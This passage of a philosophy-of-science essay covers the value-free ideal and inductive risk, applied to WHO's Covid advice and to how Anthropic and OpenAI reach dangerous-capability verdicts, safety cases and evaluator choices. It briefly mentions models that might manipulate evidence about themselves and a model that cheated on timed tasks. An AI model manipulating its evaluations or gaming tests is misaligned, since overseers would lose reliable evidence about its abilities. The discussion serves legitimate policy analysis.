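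Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht also argue that Du Bois would have to explain why scientists could not keep the public's trust by using values that the public shares. Stephen John has proposed a rule of this kind, the value-apt ideal, which forbids scientists to justify a finding by values incompatible with those of their audience. A scientist who advises one city council might follow it, but WHO addresses most of the world and would struggle to weigh masks against infections in a way that all its readers accept. Du Bois's stricter rule is easier to apply to an audience with such varied values.

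### Does disclosing values cost scientists trust?

Du Bois's argument depends on how the public reacts. Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, also appeal to public trust, but acknowledge that the claim is empirical and may not hold in every society. Kevin Elliott and colleagues tested in 2017 whether scientists lose trust when they disclose their values, and Hicks and Lobato published a replication in 2022. The replication leads Brown to doubt that trust depends on value-freedom.

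Experiments like these test only part of Du Bois's argument. They measure how people react when a scientist discloses a value, but people may react differently when she uses that value to judge evidence. A reader might like a toxicologist more for caring about public health, but still object if they learned she had accepted weak evidence for that reason. People may also react differently to a single scientist than to an organisation that keeps changing its advice during an epidemic.

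An average can also hide the division that worried Du Bois. Suppose half of the readers share a scientist's values and half reject them. If disclosure raises trust by 10 points in the first half and lowers it by 10 points in the second, average trust does not change, but the two groups are 20 points further apart. To test whether science can keep the trust of opposing factions, researchers have to measure the effect on each faction separately.

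Even a clear loss of trust would not show that scientists should leave values out. It might only tempt them to hide the values they use. Menon and Stegenga reject hiding them because they do not think trust based on a false picture of science is worth having.

Wanting to be trusted can also make scientists less accurate. Peter Sandman, a risk communication specialist, told Lewis that WHO had been reluctant both to change its mind and to tell people that it had. He thinks such organisations fear losing credibility if they admit a mistake. If he is right, WHO's concern for its credibility, which is a non-epistemic value, helped to delay the correction. Du Bois's argument therefore supports plain reporting only if scientists do not adjust their reports to protect their reputation.

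### Values and democratic decisions

Another argument from democracy does not depend on what the public happens to trust. During the pandemic governments closed schools and restricted meetings. Citizens could reasonably demand that a small group of experts should not decide such matters by its own values. Greg Lusk has set out the reasoning as follows, although he rejects it:

1. No set of non-epistemic values should have an undue influence on coercive political decisions in a democracy.
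2. If non-epistemic values play a role in the empirical justification of those decisions, they have an undue influence.
3. Non-epistemic values should therefore play no role in that justification.

Lusk denies the second premise, because values can influence a decision without influencing it unduly. For example, scientists might use values that elected representatives have chosen, as Andrew Schroeder proposes.

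Brown also doubts the first premise. He suggests that some values, such as those of the majority or those on which liberal democracy depends, have a legitimate place in democratic decisions. But the first premise forbids only undue influence, so his examples are better objections to the second. More broadly, he complains that people who use this argument rarely say which premise of the argument from inductive risk is false. In his view, they have identified a problem that any account of values in science must solve, but have not shown that science should be value-free.

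This is a fair assessment, though the problem is serious for a body like WHO, because no parliament had told it how to weigh infections against mask shortages. When scientists have no such instructions, the argument gives them a good reason to separate the evidence from the advice, so that elected governments can accept the evidence but reconsider the advice.

### An ideal that nobody should reach

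Menon and Stegenga want scientists to act as if science should be value-free, even if complete value-freedom is neither attainable nor desirable. They argue that pursuing a goal can be good even when reaching it would be bad.

Menon and Stegenga define value-freedom in terms of bifurcation points, which are steps in an inference where people with different values would draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose two officials agree that airborne spread is 30 per cent likely. One requires a likelihood of 20 per cent before she accepts it, and the other requires 50. The first concludes that the virus is airborne, and the second denies that anyone can conclude this yet. Menon and Stegenga want scientists to remove such points. They count only disagreements between values that people actually hold, since otherwise every inference would contain endless bifurcation points.

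Scientists can remove some bifurcation points by collecting more evidence. If a new experiment raised the probability to 90 per cent, both officials would accept airborne spread. Scientists can also defer the decision by reporting the 30 per cent, or state which conclusion follows under each set of values. Random assignment and blinding remove other points because they leave researchers fewer chances to favour a result.

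Each method has limits. Experiments take money and time, and some would harm their subjects. A heavily hedged report may be useless. Menon and Stegenga mention a disease ravaging a community, where the urgency may force scientists to settle for less evidence about a drug. They therefore expect scientists to stop before they have removed every bifurcation point. The influential values that remain form the minimal value set, the smallest set that these limits allow.

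Menon and Stegenga argue that scientists should aim for value-free science, rather than try to remove only the removable values, because they cannot know in advance which values those are. They compare this to a search for treasure in a desert. The treasure lies at the reachable spot closest to a red rock, which is full of snakes and surrounded by a crevasse. A traveller who cannot recognise the spot should walk towards the rock until she can go no further. New methods can also let scientists remove more values, as randomisation did when Ronald Fisher introduced it into experiments.

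Brown calls this one of the best attempts to defend the ideal but rejects it for several reasons. Menon and Stegenga admit that removing values is sometimes a bad idea. Brown argues that scientists cannot tell in advance when it is, so they have to keep weighing non-epistemic values throughout their research, which the ideal was supposed to prevent. He also accuses Menon and Stegenga of choosing convenient examples. They blame political values for the disaster in Soviet genetics under Trofim Lysenko, whereas Brown blames the Stalin regime's brutal repression of dissent.

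Menon and Stegenga could repeat that decisions about cost limit an inference without being steps in it. They point out that an Olympic sprinter who refuses to take drugs still aims to run as fast as she can. Similarly, two people may disagree about whether to spend another month collecting evidence about a virus and still draw the same conclusion from the evidence they have.

The distinction makes sense, but it saves less of the ideal than Menon and Stegenga suggest. In March 2020, one of the most important decisions for WHO's scientists was when to stop collecting evidence and speak, and they could not make it without considering the people who might fall ill. Menon and Stegenga's rule is useful as advice about what to write once scientists have decided to speak. Officials who looked for bifurcation points would have noticed that the denial of airborne spread depended on how much evidence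 they required, and could have replaced it with a report that people with different thresholds would accept.

Paul Hoyningen-Huene (2023) argues in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk* that inductive risk does not endanger objectivity, because value judgments about error do not lower the standards that science already sets and can even raise them. This fits Rudner's example of a toxic drug, where the danger is a reason to demand more evidence of safety. It fits an early warning less well, because anyone who says that a virus is airborne on weaker evidence than usual has lowered the standard. An official can avoid this by warning that the virus may be airborne and waiting for stronger evidence before saying that it is.

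### The ideal as an epistemic norm

Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht defend the value-free ideal by arguing that every ideal serves a goal, and that this one serves objectivity. On their view, opponents can refute it only by showing that value-freedom does not promote objectivity or that it obstructs some other epistemic goal. If it conflicts with a moral goal, people may have to set it aside, but it remains an epistemic ideal. For example, toxicologists would learn most by testing poisons on human beings, even though ethics forbids it.

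They apply this to Douglas's dioxin case, where the choice of significance level would hardly matter if toxicologists could afford enough rats. Non-epistemic values are therefore necessary for practical reasons but not "constitutively necessary", their term for what is needed to reach an epistemic goal even in ideal conditions.

Brown objects that this condition begs the question, because it excludes ethical reasons by definition. He also thinks that an ideal for scientists must be able to guide what they do. Robert Hudson had similarly defended the ideal in 2016 as an account of what is epistemically preferable. Brown answers that scientists need to know what is preferable all things considered.

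Brown is right that WHO could not wait for perfect evidence. Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht would not have told it to wait, since they accept that other goals may outweigh the epistemic one. They could therefore agree with Brown on everything WHO should have done and still disagree about whether the value-free ideal still holds. Their version of the ideal is useful in one way, because it reminds scientists that a shortage of evidence is a defect to fix as soon as they can. WHO, for example, could have followed its first statement with a list of the studies that would settle the question.

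Hudson has since taken a different approach, turning the arguments of the ideal's critics against them. A philosopher who uses the dioxin case against the ideal must claim that under-reporting tumours leads to weak regulation and more illness. If that claim depended on her values, anyone with other values could reject it, and her argument would persuade only people who already agreed with her. Hudson concludes that critics of the ideal rely on value-free facts and so tacitly support it. He adds that the case studies are themselves uncertain. If telling scientists to use their values might harm society, the argument from inductive risk gives philosophers a reason to hesitate before they offer that advice.

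Philosophers can accept that they too should consider what will happen if they are wrong, and that the danger of encouraging bias is a good reason to be careful about which values they allow. But people have to weigh values when deciding whether the evidence for a fact is good enough, even when the fact itself doesn't depend on anyone's values. How the virus spread in March 2020 did not depend on what anyone at WHO cared about, but WHO still had to decide how much evidence it needed before telling people.

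## Anthropic and OpenAI verdicts on dangerous models

Like WHO, companies that build advanced AI models have to reach verdicts on incomplete evidence, but their verdicts are about their own products. Before they release a model, they test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers, and the tests are rarely conclusive.

### Capability thresholds and system cards

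A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in an AI developer's safety policy, at which the developer must adopt stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Developers usually announce their verdicts in a system card, a report on a new model's abilities, how they tested it and which safeguards apply. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have adopted such documents unevenly and that most do not systematically list the ways people could misuse a model.

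One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards, known as ASL-3, that apply when a model reaches this threshold. Software monitors conversations and blocks dangerous answers, and stronger security protects the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

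A model that reaches a threshold is therefore not banned. If Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, people could use it to make weapons without these safeguards in their way. If it wrongly decides that the model is above the threshold, the filters block some harmless questions from biologists and make the model more expensive to run.

### Verdicts under doubt

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without determining that the model needed it. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some test tasks, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and said it might return to the weaker safeguards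 if further tests showed they were enough.

This followed from Anthropic's policy, under which the stronger safeguards apply if a model has reached a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Sonnet 3.7 had been far enough below, and Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, was too. It also ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, for Opus 4.

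A reader quoted in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about the difference between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Isaac Levi's distinction between believing a hypothesis and acting on it explains the difference. Anthropic acted as if Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the ASL-3 safeguards, without claiming to believe this, because it did not have enough evidence to believe the opposite.

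OpenAI reasoned in the same way in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for "High" capability, but it treated the model as High as a precaution.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" capability in cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. A company that takes precautions when it cannot rule out a danger should already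 have taken them in August, so the September verdict matters mainly because it shows what OpenAI was prepared to assert.

### Help for experts and the CB-2 threshold

In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It reached this verdict even though, according to the system card, Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

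The two statements are consistent because of how Anthropic defines the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) kept the threshold that the company had revised that May. A model crosses it if the model can substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. The model must enable a well-funded team to design and deploy a weapon that the team could otherwise have made only by recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, and the weapon must be capable of causing a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 or worse.

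If a model would cut such a project from five years to three, but the team would still need to recruit a specialist, the model would be below the threshold despite giving significant help. People who might die from the weapon have reason to care about the two years as well as the specialist, so they could not conclude from the verdict alone that the model was harmless.

Anthropic had changed the threshold's wording two weeks before it published the verdict. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The new wording is more precise, and nothing in it proves that Anthropic chose it to clear Mythos 5. But a company that revises a threshold shortly before applying it should publish its verdict under both versions, so that readers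 can tell whether the revision changed the verdict.

Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research, which a model can cross by helping to double the rate of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that progress must actually become twice as fast as before. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the old rate. The threshold would not be crossed, even though AI had doubled the rate compared with what it would have been. Anthropic reasons that steady progress gives no strong reason to expect acceleration. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. To compare that finding with the threshold, readers need to know whether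 "twice as fast" is relative to the past or to a world without AI tools.

### From a feared harm to a verdict

A developer makes several judgments before reaching a verdict. Better evidence could in principle settle the empirical ones, but the evaluative ones depend on how much people care about different outcomes.

| Judgment | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm to consider | A weapon made by people with basic scientific training | Both |
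| Which tests stand in for it | Questions about acquiring a virus | Empirical |
| How hard to try to draw out the ability | A day or a month of expert effort | Both |
| Which score counts as dangerous | 70 per cent of the tasks | Both |
| What to conclude when the result is unclear | Treat the model as dangerous | Evaluative |
| How much remaining risk to accept | One chance in 10,000 a year | Evaluative |

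Anthropic chose which harms to consider partly on factual grounds. The biosecurity experts it consulted thought AI models could add to the danger mostly by helping with long, difficult projects over many conversations. Anthropic therefore did not design its safeguards to stop a model from giving out single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. At first, its filters covered only biological weapons. But Anthropic also set a separate threshold for disasters on the scale of Covid-19 and not for attacks that kill a hundred people. No experiment could have settled that choice, which reflects a view about which harms deserve the most attention.

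Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use safer tasks that require some of the same skills. Whether success at these tasks predicts success with a weapon is an empirical question, even if nobody has yet answered it. For example, a model that answers every written question about growing a virus might be little help to someone whose cultures keep dying.

Testers who stop too early may also miss an ability that a determined criminal would find. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several answers, although it thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low. Taking several answers can make a large difference. If a model solves a task in 10 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰,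 or about 65 per cent. A criminal would benefit only if he could tell which answer was right, so the higher figure may exaggerate the danger.

Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, testers were supposed to match the effort they would expect from a real attacker. This is sensible, but testers have to guess how patient and skilled the attacker would be, and they can always keep trying for another week. When to stop depends partly on the drawbacks of another week of testing and partly on how bad it would be to miss something.

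### The same score under two rules

Suppose testers give a model a set of tasks related to biological weapons and decide in advance that a true success rate of 70 per cent or more would be dangerous. The model solves 60 per cent of the tasks. Because the number of tasks is limited, the testers can say only that its true success rate probably lies between 45 and 75 per cent.

One company calls a model dangerous only when the whole interval lies above the pass mark of 70. The interval's lower end is 45, so the company reports that the model is "not shown dangerous". Another company clears a model only when the whole interval lies below the mark. The upper end is 75, so this company reports that danger is "not ruled out". The companies agree about the score, the interval and the pass mark, and disagree only about what to conclude when the evidence is unclear. As a result, only one of them adds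 safeguards.

If the interval always extends 15 points on either side of the score, the rules give different results for every score from 55 to 85. More testing narrows this range, because using four times as many tasks would halve the width of the interval. If the model again scored 60 per cent, the interval would run from 52.5 to 67.5, and neither company would need the extra safeguards.

The formula for the evidential threshold gives the relative weight of the two errors under each rule. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate lies within the interval, with the remaining 5 per cent split equally between the two sides. The first company then waits until the probability of danger exceeds 97.5 per cent, which is reasonable only if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a missed danger. The second company adds safeguards unless the probability is below 2.5 per cent, which is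 reasonable if a missed danger is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. For a score of 60, the probability of danger is about 10 per cent on a bell curve. Anyone who thinks a missed danger is more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm should therefore add safeguards at that score.

This supports the "cannot rule out" rule for Opus 4, because a false alarm meant some blocked questions and extra computing costs, while a miss might have contributed to a massacre. It would not automatically support keeping a model off the market, because that could deprive doctors and scientists of a valuable tool.

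The rule also becomes harder to apply as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming more difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had already promised to report on the danger of sabotage by any future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold. This was a good solution because the precaution no longer depended on a verdict that was hard to reach with confidence.

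### What "safe" and "low risk" mean

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from a common engineering definition of a safe system as one that is free from unacceptable risk of harm. Engineers usually understand risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. They can rarely eliminate it, so they have to decide how much is acceptable. Fearnley and Habli point out that these decisions have no universal standard and involve value judgments. "This model is safe" is therefore a mixed claim, like a claim about poverty or well-being.

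Suppose two evaluators agree that a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill a million people. That averages 100 deaths a year. One evaluator calls the model safe because she expects it to save many more lives through medical research. The other calls it unsafe because the people who might die never agreed to take the risk. More tests of the model's abilities would not settle their disagreement.

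People also disagree about which harms count. Safety engineers have traditionally considered harm to health, property and the environment. Fearnley and Habli describe how writers on AI have extended this list to social injustice and human extinction, and to milder harms such as damage to mental well-being. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, and the company deals with other harms elsewhere. A model could therefore satisfy the policy and still be unsafe for a lonely teenager. *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that mathematics alone cannot remove this vagueness and that developers have to work out criteria for safety with the people a system affects.

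"Low risk" is also vague about probability. In October 2026 the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reported that METR had questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. That is much more reassuring if "low" means one chance in a million than if it means one in a hundred. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found this problem throughout the industry. They scored the safety policies of 12 developers against practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and all 12 scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying how to measure them.

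Without a stated scale, readers cannot compare successive models. If each new model is 25 per cent riskier than the one before, a developer can truthfully call every increase small, yet after ten releases the risk is more than nine times its starting level. If the developer defined "low" as less than one chance in 100,000 a year, readers could tell when a model no longer qualified.

Readers also need to know whether a rating compares the model with no AI or with the models already available. Suppose five companies each add a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe. Each can say that it adds little to a danger that others have created, but together they create a risk of almost 5 per cent. In its policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is relatively small. Ratings on both scales would help governments, which need the total risk to regulate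 the industry and a model's share of it to decide about that model.

### Safety cases

Companies in some older industries have to write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British nuclear engineers formally introduced the practice in 1965, and AI developers have recently begun to adopt it.

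Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the controls that each level of danger would require. The 2026 version mostly describes the argument a developer should be able to make, for example that its model will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic found fixed lists too rigid for abilities that do not exist yet. It admits that one developer's idea of a good assessment may be very different from another's.

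A safety case can make value judgments explicit. The phrase "acceptably safe" prompts readers to ask who finds the risk acceptable, and anyone making a full argument has to state how much risk remains. But somebody still has to decide when the argument is strong enough. Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards" for models that could automate AI research, because such models might manipulate the evidence about themselves. For a similar reason, Rudner asked for more confidence in claims about a toxic drug than in claims about belt buckles.

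Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Aircraft engines are safe to use because engineers reduced the dangers throughout the design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. AI safety cases tend to concentrate on the finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. In one published example, researchers cite test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but give no argument linking the results to the claim. Such an argument matters because a model may fail a test for reasons that would not stop it in the real world, such as a tester's poor instructions.

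They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to confirm a decision it has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for their effect on how people think, and would rather developers focused on collecting evidence. The two complaints are compatible, since someone who has to argue that a product is safe will look for reasons to believe it, and is less likely to fool herself if she started collecting evidence of danger before the product existed.

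### Reporting capability and leaving release to others

A defender of the value-free ideal can reply that evaluators should report only what a model can do and let others decide whether to release it. In the invented example, they would publish the score of 60 per cent and the interval from 45 to 75. A government could then apply its own pass mark, rule for unclear results and limit on the remaining risk. Jeffrey wanted scientists to treat the polio vaccine this way.

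The reply works well for those three judgments, and evaluators should follow it where they can. Governments could also choose in advance which harms evaluators should consider.

It works less well for the effort testers put into drawing out a model's ability. They can report how scores improve with effort, for instance from 40 per cent after a day to 60 per cent after a month, and readers can then decide which level of effort best matches the attacker they fear. But the testers had to stop at some point, and a model that was still improving might have reached 75 per cent after another month. Climate scientists face a similar difficulty when they decide how many models to run.

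Secrecy is a greater obstacle here than in most fields. Anthropic does not publish the details of the biological threats it considers most serious, because they could give someone ideas for an attack. A reader who knows only that a model scored 60 per cent on unspecified tasks cannot sensibly choose a pass mark. Evaluators can share the details with a government under strict controls, but other readers have to rely on someone else's verdict.

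Risk also depends on more than a model's capability. In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers adopt and how they test them. Evaluators therefore also have to say how well the safeguards work, and they face the same difficulties in deciding how long to spend trying to break those safeguards.

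Anthropic separates some of these tasks within the company. Its experts assess the risks and draft a report, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, so it goes well beyond a statement of capability. The value-free reply would be more convincing if the people who decided on release did not work for the company that sells the model.

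### The developer's stake

A false alarm mostly harms the developer, while a missed danger mostly harms the public. Suppose that needless safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit to the company, and that a missed danger causes a loss of 99, of which the company bears only 2 through lawsuits and lost customers. From the public's point of view, the company should add safeguards when the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. If the company considers only its own losses, its threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or about 33 per cent. The model that scored 60 per cent in the example has a probability of danger of about 10 per cent, so the public would want safeguards and the company would not.

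The company could reach this verdict without distorting any evidence, so Douglas's rule about indirect roles would allow it, as in the bisphenol A case. The better objection is that nobody authorized the company to ignore 97 of the 99 units.

The companies' conduct is mixed evidence of how strongly such interests influence them. Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted extra costs when they could not rule out danger, but Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent still went on sale immediately, so those verdicts cost relatively little. Delays cost more, but Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. It also began to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, though Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days.

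Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that before the sale the company announced it had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Such an announcement might worry investors, so it is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic conceals every inconvenient verdict. But it might also impress them, since a model powerful enough to need special safeguards is likely to be useful.

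Stelling and colleagues found few independent checks on such interests. Anthropic's policy had the highest overall score of the 12, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Seven of the developers scored zero for involving internal auditors. These scores measure what companies promise in writing, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, which gives written promises some force but also gives companies a reason to keep them vague.

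### The competitor condition

Anthropic's old policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with commitments that depend on its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

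Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case for safety or has at least matched its competitors' safeguards. In other situations, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

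The reasoning is sound if its factual assumptions are true. Suppose Anthropic's model would add 1 chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe. If Anthropic withdrew it and customers moved to a competitor whose model added 2 in 1,000, the world would become more dangerous. If the competitor's model added only 0.5 in 1,000, the world would become safer. A company that weighs the consequences of error should therefore consider the risk from competitors' models when deciding whether to release its own. That risk doesn't change what the company's model can do, so it should not affect whether evaluators say the model has crossed a threshold.

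The competitor condition is weak because doubt about other companies releases Anthropic from its promise to delay, whereas doubt about a model led to more caution under the rule it applied to Opus 4. According to the policy, Anthropic will in many cases not have enough information to tell which situation it is in. If two leading developers adopted the same condition and neither knew enough about the other, neither would have to stop, and each would benefit from believing the worst about its rival.

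*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, notes that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The old promise was therefore weaker than it looked. To guard against convenient reasoning, Anthropic has added a rule for cases where the argument that others are just as dangerous plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. The chief executive then needs explicit approval from both the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board. This is better than leaving the decision to the executives, though both bodies are still part of Anthropic's own governance.

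### Outside evaluators

Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people who carry out a review may not have relatives or partners there. The policy advises against choosing a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers see a nearly unredacted report and can publish their disagreements, as long as they don't reveal confidential details.

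Anthropic has to arrange a full review of this kind only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed that threshold, so if it wrongly decides that the model has not, it may no longer have to arrange the review that might have exposed the mistake. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, and in October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

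Under the policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, which they get at about the same time as the board and the trust. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before those bodies consider the report, but does not yet require this. Reviewers who publish after a decision can embarrass the company and influence the next decision, but by then people may already be using the model.

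An outside evaluator with no shares in Anthropic has no financial reason to underestimate a model's danger, but she still needs a pass mark and a rule for unclear results. If she adopts the company's rule, her verdict will reflect the company's view of which error is worse, however honest she is. Anthropic suggests that outside bodies, preferably backed by national regulation, should eventually decide which arguments for safety are adequate. A government could give evaluators a rule in advance, such as requiring safeguards unless the probability of danger is below 2.5 per cent. Evaluators would still have to decide when they had tried hard enough to get a model to show an ability, and they could publish how long they spent trying.

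## Two AI measurements that depend on a choice

An evaluator who publishes her full results still has to summarise them, and most readers will see only the summary. Two measurements from 2026 show how much the summary can depend on a choice. In one, researchers tested whether AI models help beginners in a biology laboratory, and the results justify both a reassuring headline and a worrying one. In the other, testers estimated how long a task an OpenAI model can complete, and the estimate varied more than twentyfold depending on how they scored the runs in which the model cheated.

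### A laboratory trial with novices

AI models now outperform experts on many written tests of biology, but a beginner with good written advice may still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups worked without instruction, using low-risk materials, on tasks that model part of the work of making a virus.

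The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five without them (6.6 per cent). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, warns that one or two lucky participants could swing such a result. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead, at 7.8 per cent.

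After the trial, the researchers also fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks, including a warm-up and an extension. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This analysis deserves less weight than a planned one because the researchers had not registered it in advance, but it uses much more of the data.

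### Two accurate headlines

A journalist could accurately report the trial as "no significant help found" or as "substantial help not excluded". Many readers will take the first headline to mean that AI models do not help, and if that is wrong, developers may relax safeguards that are needed. Many will take the second as a warning, and if the models are little help, developers may add filters that only hinder biologists. A journalist who fears an attack therefore has a reason to choose the second headline, and one who wants faster medical research has a reason to choose the first.

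As with the lack of reports of airborne Covid-19, the trial is reassuring only if the researchers would probably have noticed an effect. Suppose AI models double the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent and there are 76 people in each group. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(0.066 × 0.934/76 + 0.132 × 0.868/76) ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 percentage points. The true difference of 6.6 points is then only 1.37 standard errors. By the same normal approximation as for the rat tumours, a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, with a cut-off of 1.96 standard errors, would detect the doubling with probability Φ(1.37 − 1.96), or about 28 per cent. The trial's own test was one-sided, with a cut-off of 1.645, which raises the figure to about 39 per cent. In either case the researchers would be more likely to miss a doubling than to find it.

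Hong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI models and 40.4 per cent with them, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect 90 per cent of the time. To detect a doubling from 6.6 per cent as reliably, they would have needed about 350 per group. Five people in the internet group succeeded, so 13 of the 77 people with AI models would have had to succeed for the result to be significant.

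The trial is better evidence against the very large effects that many people had expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts before the results were known. The median forecasts were 12 per cent without AI models and 27 per cent with them. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, a sensible response to informative but weak evidence.

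The Bayesian estimate is more useful for making a decision than either headline. If the logarithm of the effect follows a bell curve, the interval for the core tasks implies about a 7 per cent chance that AI models at least double the success rate, and about a 30 per cent chance that they raise it by at least half. An official who worries only about a doubling should add safeguards if missing such an effect would be more than about 13 times as bad as adding them needlessly. For an official who worries about any increase of at least half, the threshold is about 2.3 times as bad. Both can use the same estimate, even though they disagree about how much help would be substantial.

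The estimate still applies only to beginners using mid-2025 models under the conditions of the trial. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the study, argues in a post for METR (2026) that such trials may underestimate what AI models can do, because many participants are slow to learn how to use them. For example, 40 per cent of participants with access to models never uploaded an image for advice. He concludes that trials cannot be the only basis for judging risk. He thinks it may be tolerable to release a model before the next trial if the developer can tighten its safeguards later, but not if the release is irreversible.

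### Choosing what to measure

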